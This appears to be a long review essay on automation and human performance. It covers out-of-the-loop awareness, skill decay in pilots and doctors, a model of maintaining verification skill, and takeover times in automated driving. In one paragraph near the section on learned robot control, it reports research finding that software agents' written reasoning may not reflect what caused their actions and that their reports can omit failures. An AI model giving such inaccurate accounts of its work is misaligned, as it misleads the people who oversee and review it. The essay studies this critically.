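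Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. To choose a route, a person has to compare the options and find a reason to reject each of the others, but they can approve one just by finding nothing wrong with it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the passive role as observing another controller's actions and agreeing or disagreeing with them. Slamecka and Graf described a similar pattern in 1978, called the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. Ruth remembers the steps because she had to decide whether to use the alley.

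The experiment doesn't quite prove this explanation. Students who worked without the expert system had also just practised the decisions they would face when it failed, while students under full automation had not. Some of the delay may therefore have come from being out of practice, even within a single session. Surprise could also have slowed students who had not expected to decide anything.

People can also lose track of what a robot is doing when automation hides a fault, even if they are thinking hard. Kaber and Endsley recount how a pilot was unaware of a gradual engine failure on a Boeing 747 because the autopilot compensated for it. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control. As Bainbridge had warned, even an active, attentive pilot might have missed a problem that the autopilot was hiding. Involving people more in decisions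 would help with passive processing, but they would still need better instruments to detect hidden faults.

### Better understanding, worse recovery

Kaber and Endsley gave an early account of their next experiment in a 1997 paper and a fuller one in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes in time and received penalties for those that reached the deadline. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the student or the computer had to choose which to deal with first.

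The researchers split the work into monitoring the screen, generating possible plans, selecting one and implementing it. They divided these jobs between person and computer in ten ways, including the following five:

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Generating plans | Selecting a plan | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
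| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times at random intervals, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions covering all three levels of awareness.

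While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where the computer helped carry out plans that a person had made. After a failure, they recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been using batch processing or automated decision making. Both arrangements had let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students recovered slowly because they had been concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the current state of the screen.

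A delivery-robot operator could do the same thing. Suppose she has entered six waypoints and is planning the seventh when the robot gets stuck at the second. She has been working actively the whole time, but she has to go back and find out what is in front of the robot.

The freezes showed differences only in comprehension. Students understood the situation better when the computer selected the plan, alone or jointly with them, than under manual control or the other arrangements. A theory of passive processing would predict roughly the opposite. Kaber and Endsley argue that selecting plans on top of their other duties left students less time to take in what was on the screen. The 1999 paper also reports lower workload when the computer made the decisions.

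Automated decision making therefore improved students' understanding of the task but worsened their recovery from failure. The questions may have tested the wrong knowledge, since a student could understand the priorities well and still not know which box to click at that moment. Another possible reason is that the researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they could not check whether a student who understood the screen when a failure happened recovered well from it. The result could also be due to chance, because thirty students doing two failure trials each gave only about six trials per arrangement.

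Sethumadhavan (2009) and Clark and colleagues (2017) found a closer connection between situation awareness and how long people took to resume manual control after an automation problem. Awareness probably helps people recover, but a high score on a general test of it does not guarantee that they know the particular thing they will need.

### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to know whether more automation helped while it worked and did harm when it failed. Few of the original reports gave the size of their effects in a usable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The measure they used, Kendall's tau, compares conditions two at a time. When no conditions tie, its formula is:

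τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Four degrees of automation make six pairs. If performance after a failure got worse at every step up in automation, all six pairs would be in opposite orders and τ would be −1. If one pair went the other way, τ would be (1 − 5) ÷ 6, or about −0.67. A value near zero means there was no steady trend. The averages across experiments were:

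| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The benefit during normal operation is more consistent than the harm after a failure. That harm appeared in five of the nine experiments that tested for it. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change reliably in four and rose in two.

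These averages describe how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. A τ of −1 could represent a delay of half a second or half a minute, so a company can't use it to estimate how many extra accidents a more automated robot would cause. The researchers also counted any statistically insignificant difference as a tie. A τ of zero from a small experiment could therefore mean that automation made no difference, or that too few people took part to show one.

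Looking for a steady trend can also miss harm. In Endsley and Kaber's box task, the τ for recovery was very close to zero even though they had found clear harm, because the two worst arrangements were near opposite ends of the scale. The meta-analysis also codes workload in that experiment as rising strongly with automation, which is puzzling because the 1999 paper reports lower workload when the computer made the decisions.

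The most useful finding for designers was that the trade-off was much stronger in six experiments where automation selected actions as well as analysing information, with an average τ of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. For a delivery robot, this would be the step from labelling an obstacle on the operator's screen to choosing the way round it. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure was a serious concern, which fits well with the idea of passive processing. But the average is less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments had measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group Onnasch belonged to.

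### The robots among them

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) tested different degrees of automation with telerobots, robots that people control from a distance. Their study is closer to the case of the delivery robot than the studies that used navigation decisions or coloured boxes. The participants had only one task, so distraction by other duties does not explain the results.

The results of the meta-analysis were what Bainbridge would have expected. More automation was associated with somewhat better performance while the system worked (τ = +0.32), worse performance after it broke down (−0.41), lower awareness (−0.63) and lower workload (−0.78). People found the job easier as they lost track of what the system was doing. Operators could find this problem hard to notice, since an easy shift may feel like one that is under control.

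In a second robot experiment, reported in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and two colleagues had people control a simulated space robot arm, both in routine conditions and when something unusual happened. Onnasch and colleagues used results from a then-unpublished project by the same four researchers. In those results, more automation had the strongest possible link with both better routine performance and lower awareness.

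Two robot experiments with similar results are encouraging for the theory, but both were laboratory studies of people who did not operate robots for a living. Experienced operators might know where to look when a robot fails, or know how it usually behaves well enough to fill in what they missed, while a beginner would have to work all of this out.

### Professionals in a full-scale simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent years studying nuclear power plant operators, thought this gap was serious. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. One of the four used military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. The four experiments gave almost no support for the trade-off. Only one, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured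 performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect.

They argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from a task that students can learn in a few hours may not carry over to complex systems. In a talk the same year, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) listed realistic simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. They thought models built on levels of automation had done little to predict the results of such studies.

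They also doubted that real machines could be ranked from less to more automated. Several airlines had tried training pilots with a simple scale of automation levels but dropped it, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations. A delivery robot might be hard to place on such a scale for the same reason. One model might steer itself but need a person to decide what to do at every obstacle, while another leaves the steering to a person but brakes automatically.

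*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack model with eight licensed crews of three in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. The crews ran test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In every scenario a valve stuck open. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or harm their handling of the fault, and it improved their situation awareness, although the model predicted a decline.

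Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not.
- The awareness measure asked how important various plant readings were, not what they were.
- The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
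- The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the fault.

The first objection matters a great deal for robots. If a wheel jams while the navigation software keeps working, the operator has to deal with the fault, but the robot can still track its position and plan a route. If the navigation software itself fails, the operator has to deal with the fault without that help. Wickens and colleagues noted that more automation could plausibly make the jammed wheel easier to handle. The stuck valve is a fair test of whether automation makes people worse at dealing with equipment faults, but it doesn't show what happens when people have to take over the automated work.

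The objection about awareness is also strong. The crews rated the importance of eight readings at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened. An experienced operator can also know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Colin would likewise have rated "where the alley leads" as very important if asked, even though he didn't know where it led.

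The crews' ratings are harder to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because the performance measures showed no effect, while Wickens and colleagues thought this dismissed the most relevant data. People can feel out of touch and still cope, perhaps because the feeling makes them check more carefully. With so few crews, the ratings are a reason to investigate further, but they don't show that anyone handled the fault worse.

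Small samples weaken both sides' use of the evidence from professionals. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition, so a finding of "no significant effect" in those studies is very weak evidence that there was no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning were right that nobody had shown the trade-off convincingly among professionals, but they went too far in concluding that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Wickens and colleagues themselves granted that it was still an open question whether the model applied to real work.

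Accidents provide some evidence that trained crews doing real work can lose track of what the automation is doing. Gawron (2019) documented 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and by Endsley's count 58% of them involved people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. But a collection of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots took over successfully. It also can't show whether less automation would have led to fewer crashes overall, which is the comparison the lumberjack effect is about.

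### What would settle it

In a decisive experiment, professional operators would work in a realistic simulator of their own job, with at least two degrees of automation. Researchers would measure how well the operators did while the automation worked, freeze the simulation to ask them about actual readings, and then make the automation itself fail without warning. Only the first failure would test operators who weren't expecting one. In Jamieson and Skraaning's study, a valve stuck open in all four scenarios, so the crews had good reason to expect trouble after the first.

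Counting only first failures makes the experiment expensive, because each crew provides only one useful observation. Suppose 90% of crews recover in time with less automation and 60% do with more. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this alarming drop at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 32 crews in each group. With three people in a crew, that is 192 licensed operators, each giving up about a day of work. This helps explain why researchers reuse eight crews. Robot companies could run the experiment for less money, because one operator often works alone and a company could schedule simulated failures as part of normal training.

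The experiment should also vary what else the operators have to do. Automation frees attention, which people can use to follow the task more closely or to do something else. Kaber and Endsley (2004) and Ma and Kaber (2005) found that the gain in awareness disappeared when people had a second task. The nuclear crews had no competing work, which might explain why their awareness improved. That would fit the finding of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh that people monitored well when monitoring was all they did. But Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the number of tasks affected the trade-off, although with so few experiments they could easily have missed an effect.

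If professionals recovered just as well under high automation while doing other work, Bainbridge's claim about missing knowledge would apply mainly to beginners. If they recovered badly only when busy, the company could keep the automation and cut their other duties. If they recovered badly even with nothing else to do, neither experience nor a lighter workload would be enough, and operators would need to keep making some decisions themselves. How long they need to catch up is a separate question, most important in vehicles.

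### Robots with learned control

The experiments so far used automation that followed fairly stable rules. Many newer machines run on learned control programs, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out rules for each situation. If a delivery robot has a written rule to stop whenever something comes within a metre, an operator can learn the rule and predict the robot's next move. A learned program may also stop the robot at about a metre most of the time, but let it carry on past a pushchair for reasons no one can read from the program. The operator can see where the robot is and may understand the street well, but would have the most difficulty predicting what the robot will do next, which is projection, the third of Endsley's levels.

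Recent work on software agents suggests how this might affect people. Mitchell and colleagues review research showing that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions, and that its reports can omit failures. They also describe experienced programmers who relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and who became mentally distant from the code they had to review. The agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them properly, so more information on the screen does not necessarily improve people's awareness, and an inaccurate explanation could reduce it.

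This evidence comes from software. Unlike programmers, robot operators can see a wrong turn on camera, but they can still be mistaken about the cause. Suppose a robot displays "turning left to avoid puddle" when its control program has mistaken a shadow for a kerb. An operator who believes the message could, with complete confidence, give the wrong reason for the turn.

Freeze tests could detect this if researchers asked people to predict the robot's behavior, for example where it will be in ten seconds, and then resumed the simulation to check. Asking why the robot turned left would reward people for repeating the message on the screen. Displays that communicate a robot's intentions would have to pass the same prediction test, since an operator who is about to take over needs to know what the robot will do next, whatever reason it has displayed.

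## Losing the skill to do the task

An operator can know exactly what a robot is doing and still be unable to steer it. Suppose three operators each take over a delivery robot on a narrow pavement and scrape it along a parked van. Moira steered robots by hand for five years, but the software has done all the steering for the past four. Dev joined last spring and has only watched. Aisha still steers by hand every week and does it well, but she followed the path suggested on the screen even though she could see the van.

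Moira has lost the skill, Dev never learned it, and Aisha has it but didn't use it. A refresher course might be enough for Moira, while Dev would have to learn from the beginning. More practice would do little for Aisha, whose mistake was automation bias. If the company switched off the suggested path and tested all three, Aisha would pass and the other two would fail. Only an old test result would show that Moira had once been good at the task, and studies of working professionals often lack such results.

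Calling a more experienced colleague may not help. Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor called in to take over will also struggle without recent practice.

### Which skills fade first

Bainbridge expected both manual skill and working knowledge to fade, and later research suggests that losing the thinking skills is the bigger problem. Gan and Gan (2026) summarise two reviews in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that unused skills decay, and that they decay faster on tasks that demand thinking or accuracy than on physical ones. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) found that skill retention in safety-critical professions depended on the initial training, on practice or refreshers, and on how complex the task was.

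Pushing a delivery robot's joystick is mostly physical. Working out from the cameras where the robot is when the map has failed is mostly mental, and steering through a tight gap between two bollards requires accuracy. If the reviews apply, Moira's feel for the joystick should outlast the other two abilities. If the joystick still feels natural after a year without using it, she may wrongly conclude that she has forgotten nothing.

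### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are the best-known test case for the claim, since the autopilot flies most of a modern flight and nearly all pilots first learned to fly without one. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

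This fits the finding of Arthur and colleagues. It also matters for robots, because an operator whose robot has lost its position needs this kind of thinking. But 16 pilots is a small sample, and without results from earlier in their careers, we can't tell how much skill each had lost.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot follows the instruments down towards the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found a link between recent flying and manual handling in the simulator.

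This probably doesn't contradict Casner's finding that hand control lasts, because a precision approach tests accuracy. A pilot could control the aircraft safely, so that their hand control looked "mostly intact" to an examiner, while holding the approach path less exactly than before.

The link with recent practice may also exist because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign practice to some pilots and not others, or follow the same pilots for years. Practice is also hard to measure. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the aviation regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

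### Doctors with the software switched off

The most direct before-and-after evidence comes from medicine, though it concerns a visual aid rather than a robot. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the same video and mark anything suspicious. The doctor still steers the tube and decides what to remove, so the software takes over only part of the visual search.

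Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then came on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on the others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in roughly the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

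Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Inexperience can't explain the fall, because each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years in practice.

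A change in the patients may explain part of the result. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software on. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the researchers could not adjust for factors they had not recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thought some confounding probably remained. She also noted that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the tube, which can strongly affect how much they find.

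With the software on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the software made up for only part of the loss, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their data fit both.

The fall was largest at the centre that had started highest, where detection dropped by 12.1 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression would less easily explain why detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these growths were too rare for the study to reveal a modest loss.

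Even if the fall was real, lack of practice would be an odd explanation, because the doctors did at least 648 examinations without the software in the second period, not many fewer than in the first. They were not in Moira's position. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. If that habit carried over to the days when it was off, the doctors would resemble Aisha, except that they had no green line to follow.

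Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call deskilling "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing the whole bowel lining to the camera. They think this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. That may be right about medicine in general, but it offers little reassurance to a patient examined when the software is off. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

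A larger study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The measure was slightly different, namely the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

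| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. This result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The software had not helped them while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and therefore lost little skill by using it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, and ordinary learning over those two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

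*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors that also found no decline. In examinations without the software, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

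Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. They tested Norwegian doctors after the software had been removed for good, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with it and days without. The effect might therefore be real but temporary. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that gives up the software than for a company with robots. A robot operator who takes over in the middle of a shift is still used to the machine doing the work, and so is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones.

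### Newcomers who never learn

We can't learn much from these studies about Dev, a newcomer who only watches and so has no skill to lose. The pilots had already learned to fly, and even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

The best evidence on how robots affect newcomers comes from surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional operations at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant. A trainee starts by holding tissue aside, moves on to sewing and then cutting, and does more of the operation as the surgeon gains confidence in them. With a surgical robot, one surgeon at a console can control all the instruments, so the trainee's help is optional. Trainees in Beane's study spent much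 of their time watching.

Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they learned mostly outside the approved training. They specialised early at the expense of their general education, rehearsed on their own, and operated near the limits of their ability with little supervision. A hospital that looked only at these trainees might conclude that its training worked.

The surgeon in Beane's study controlled the robot's instruments throughout, so this was not supervisory control. Trainees lost practice because the experienced surgeon no longer needed them, not because a machine had taken over the decisions. This makes the finding broader than Bainbridge's argument, since a robot can interrupt newcomers' training without automating the skill they are supposed to learn. However, observations and interviews can show how trainees missed out on practice, but not how many more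 mistakes they later made.

A delivery company that switches to robots could easily leave its new workers with less practice. When couriers walked the routes, a new courier could go along and take over the easy streets. But an experienced operator at a screen, with 30 seconds to free a robot, has every reason to do it herself instead of letting a trainee try.

People who do a task with AI help can also miss out on learning it. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the help. The experiment was about software, but it suggests that people "trained with automation" can differ widely in how much they have learned. Dev might learn a good deal if he had to choose a path before the screen displayed one.

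### Why a better checker can mean less practice

Gan and Gan show mathematically how people could lose skill even in an organisation that pays the full cost of every error it misses. In their model, people look for errors with help from an automatic checker, and the main example is reviewing software changes. For delivery robots, the checker could be a program that looks for unsafe routes before an operator approves them.

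The model works like this:

1. People and the checker each contribute evidence about whether there is an error. The evidence adds up, so that d′² = baseline + human skill + checker, where d′ is the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. The baseline is what people could tell without special training.
2. The organisation accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, 5% in the illustration. The total evidence then determines what share of errors it detects.
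3. Skill shrinks by 15% each period unless practice or training replaces it, and both cost money.
4. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors, knowing that the checker sometimes fails.

A better checker reduces the benefit of human skill, because extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. Suppose a weak checker provides 2.25 units of evidence and a strong one provides 16. Raising human skill from 0.48 to 5.12 units increases detection from about 53% to 86.8% with the weak checker, but only from 99.3% to about 99.9% with the strong one. The training costs the same in both cases but improves detection far less with the strong checker, so an organisation that has one stops maintaining the skill.

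Gan and Gan calculated where this leads after the checker has worked for a long time and then stops:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker keeps a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff detect only slightly more errors than people with no special training, who would detect 12.6%. The staff start rebuilding their skill at once, so most of the gap has closed ten periods later.

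Over a long history that includes the failures, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. But during failures it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error does during a failure. A company that loses a few grocery bags might accept it, while one whose robots share a road with cyclists might insist on a minimum level of detection at all times, even at extra cost.

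An organisation's people could also be more suspicious during a failure. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, its people would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill. The delivery company would then hold back many more harmless routes.

All these figures are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the parameters rather than estimating them from a workplace, and a "period" could be a week or a year. The direction of the effect also depends on assumptions, including that human skill adds something even while the checker works. If people mattered only after a failure, a checker that performed better while working would not by itself make their skill less valuable. An operator who does nothing until a robot stops and signals for help is close to this case. The company might still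 let that operator's skill fade because the robot seldom stopped, but the model leaves this out by holding the frequency of failures constant.

Another assumption is that a person's skill and the checker can substitute for each other. But some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing detailed warnings that only an expert can interpret. In that case, a better tool could be a reason to train people more.

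### How much skill to hold in reserve

A company might reply that it will retrain its operators if the software ever fails. Gan and Gan use a simple calculation to show why this may be too late. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the failure begins takes four periods to count. If they start with exactly 1, their skill develops like this:

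- at the start of the failure: 1
- one period later: 0.9
- two periods later: 0.81
- three periods later: 0.729

They meet the requirement at first and fall short at the next three points. The new training then takes effect, but it can't undo the errors they have already missed. To still have 1 after three periods of loss, they need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods until training counts − 1)

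The reserve they need grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods to have an effect, they would need to start with about 2.09, more than twice the requirement.

The calculation assumes that no earlier training is about to take effect, that the failure lasts until the new training takes effect, and that doing the work by hand during the failure doesn't restore any skill. The last assumption may be too pessimistic for robot operators. If a company withdrew its navigation software and Moira had to steer by hand all day, she would probably be much better by the end of the week, though the first few days could be expensive.

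The reserve also doesn't help until somebody realises that the software has failed. During a silent failure, the organisation with the strong checker would keep relying on it. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers, and testing people on such cases without the checker. The scores would show whether the checker had become worse without anyone noticing, and whether people had lost their skill or were deferring to the machine.

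Such tests need many cases. With 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that do not, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for the organisation with the intermediate checker. A test of that size is precise enough to show that the organisation's people are far below a target of 90% detection, but not to detect the skill they would lose in a single period without practice. A company that tested its operators once a year on a handful of planted faults could therefore miss a steady decline for a long time.

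## Taking over in the time available

An operator who knows the situation and has kept in practice can still run out of time. Bainbridge claimed that people who take over from a machine must act quickly and in harder conditions than usual. It is nearly true by definition that the conditions are harder, but less obvious that speed is a special problem. A driver steering by hand also has only a second or two to react when a child runs into the road, so someone taking over is worse off only if they have more to do in that time.

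Suppose that Nadia is reading messages on her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway towards a broken-down lorry. When the car signals that she must take over, she has to:

1. notice the signal;
2. look up at the road;
3. understand what is there, including the van beside her;
4. choose between braking and changing lanes;
5. act, by getting her hands and feet to the controls and using them;
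6. stabilise the car, so that it holds its lane and a sensible speed.

A driver who had been steering would already have his hands on the wheel and would probably know about the van, so he could start at about the fourth step. The steps can overlap or happen in a different order; Nadia might grab the wheel first and look for the van afterwards.

Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the signal, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first steering or braking. Many count the driver as having acted once the wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of the way. This makes takeovers hard to measure, because a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the situation still gets a very short takeover time.

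### The first touch

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measured takeover times. It combines 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants and reports 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

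| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something that is not hand-held | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the signal | −0.54 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
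| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference, even though people generally react more slowly as they get older. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

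Drivers were slowest to take over when they had the most time. In the experiment with the slowest average, they used about 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* reports that 26 drivers who read a newspaper or watched the system, then took over with no urgency, took substantially longer than drivers in earlier studies of more urgent takeovers. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat, so a long takeover time doesn't show that they couldn't have acted sooner.

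A short takeover time doesn't show that a driver responded well. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds' warning they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. Zhang and colleagues point out that very short takeover times can be a sign of danger, because they tend to occur when a driver has to swerve or brake hard.

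### Steadying the car

Drivers taking over from automation need much longer to control the car well than to touch the controls. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, reported results for 37 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. They travelled along a three-lane motorway while the automation steered and kept to a target speed of 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes and gave them control for a minute. In another, it switched off whenever they looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more.

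For the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, the cars held their lanes well and the drivers made few steering corrections. The corrections then increased sharply and the cars wandered more, and steering settled down only after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers took around ten seconds to resume control. If so, the cars held their lanes at first mostly because the automation had left them lined up with a gently curving motorway, where they needed little steering for a while. Good lane position in those ten seconds would therefore not show that a driver had resumed control.

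It took 35 to 40 seconds for ordinary driving to settle after the first switch-off in each drive, when no obstacle lay ahead and drivers had no reason to hurry. In an emergency, a driver who had to brake for a lorry could have done so sooner, though perhaps clumsily.

Merat and colleagues also concluded that drivers regained control better when they expected the automation to switch off. Drivers' eyes settled on the road more steadily after the regular switch-offs. But in the other drive, the automation switched off because the driver was looking away from the road, so the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of inattention. The difference in how far the cars wandered was not statistically significant.

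A smaller American study found a similar gap between taking the controls and driving normally. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues gave 20 people trivia questions to answer on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. At roadworks, missing lane markings and similar events, the drivers took physical control an average of 4.13 seconds after the warning. Their steering remained unusually variable for up to 30 seconds, and their gaze often took more than 20 seconds to return to normal. The researchers estimated that drivers could be in control for 15 to 25 seconds while still at risk of missing a new hazard.

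Part of the delay in gaze may come from how the researchers calculated it. They averaged each driver's gaze over a running window of 17 seconds and estimated when the share of time spent looking at the road would reach 70%. If the window covered the previous 17 seconds, even someone who stared at the road from takeover onward would need about 12 seconds to reach 70%. This problem affects the steering results less, and Merat's team found a similar delay using separate five-second slices. Drivers probably do take tens of seconds to settle, but their eyes may return to the road sooner than in the American figures.

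Schwarz and colleagues listed regaining full situation awareness as a phase of takeover but did not try to measure it. A driver whose eyes and steering look normal may still not know about the van.

These experiments show that takeovers take time, but testing Bainbridge's claim also requires comparing them with manual control. In 2009, Merat and Jamson found that drivers reacted to a critical event significantly later when automation was driving than when they were driving themselves. This supports the claim more directly than any average takeover time does, because drivers using automation had less time left to deal with the same event.

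### From seconds to metres

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres a second. The distance it travels during a warning is simply:

distance = speed × time

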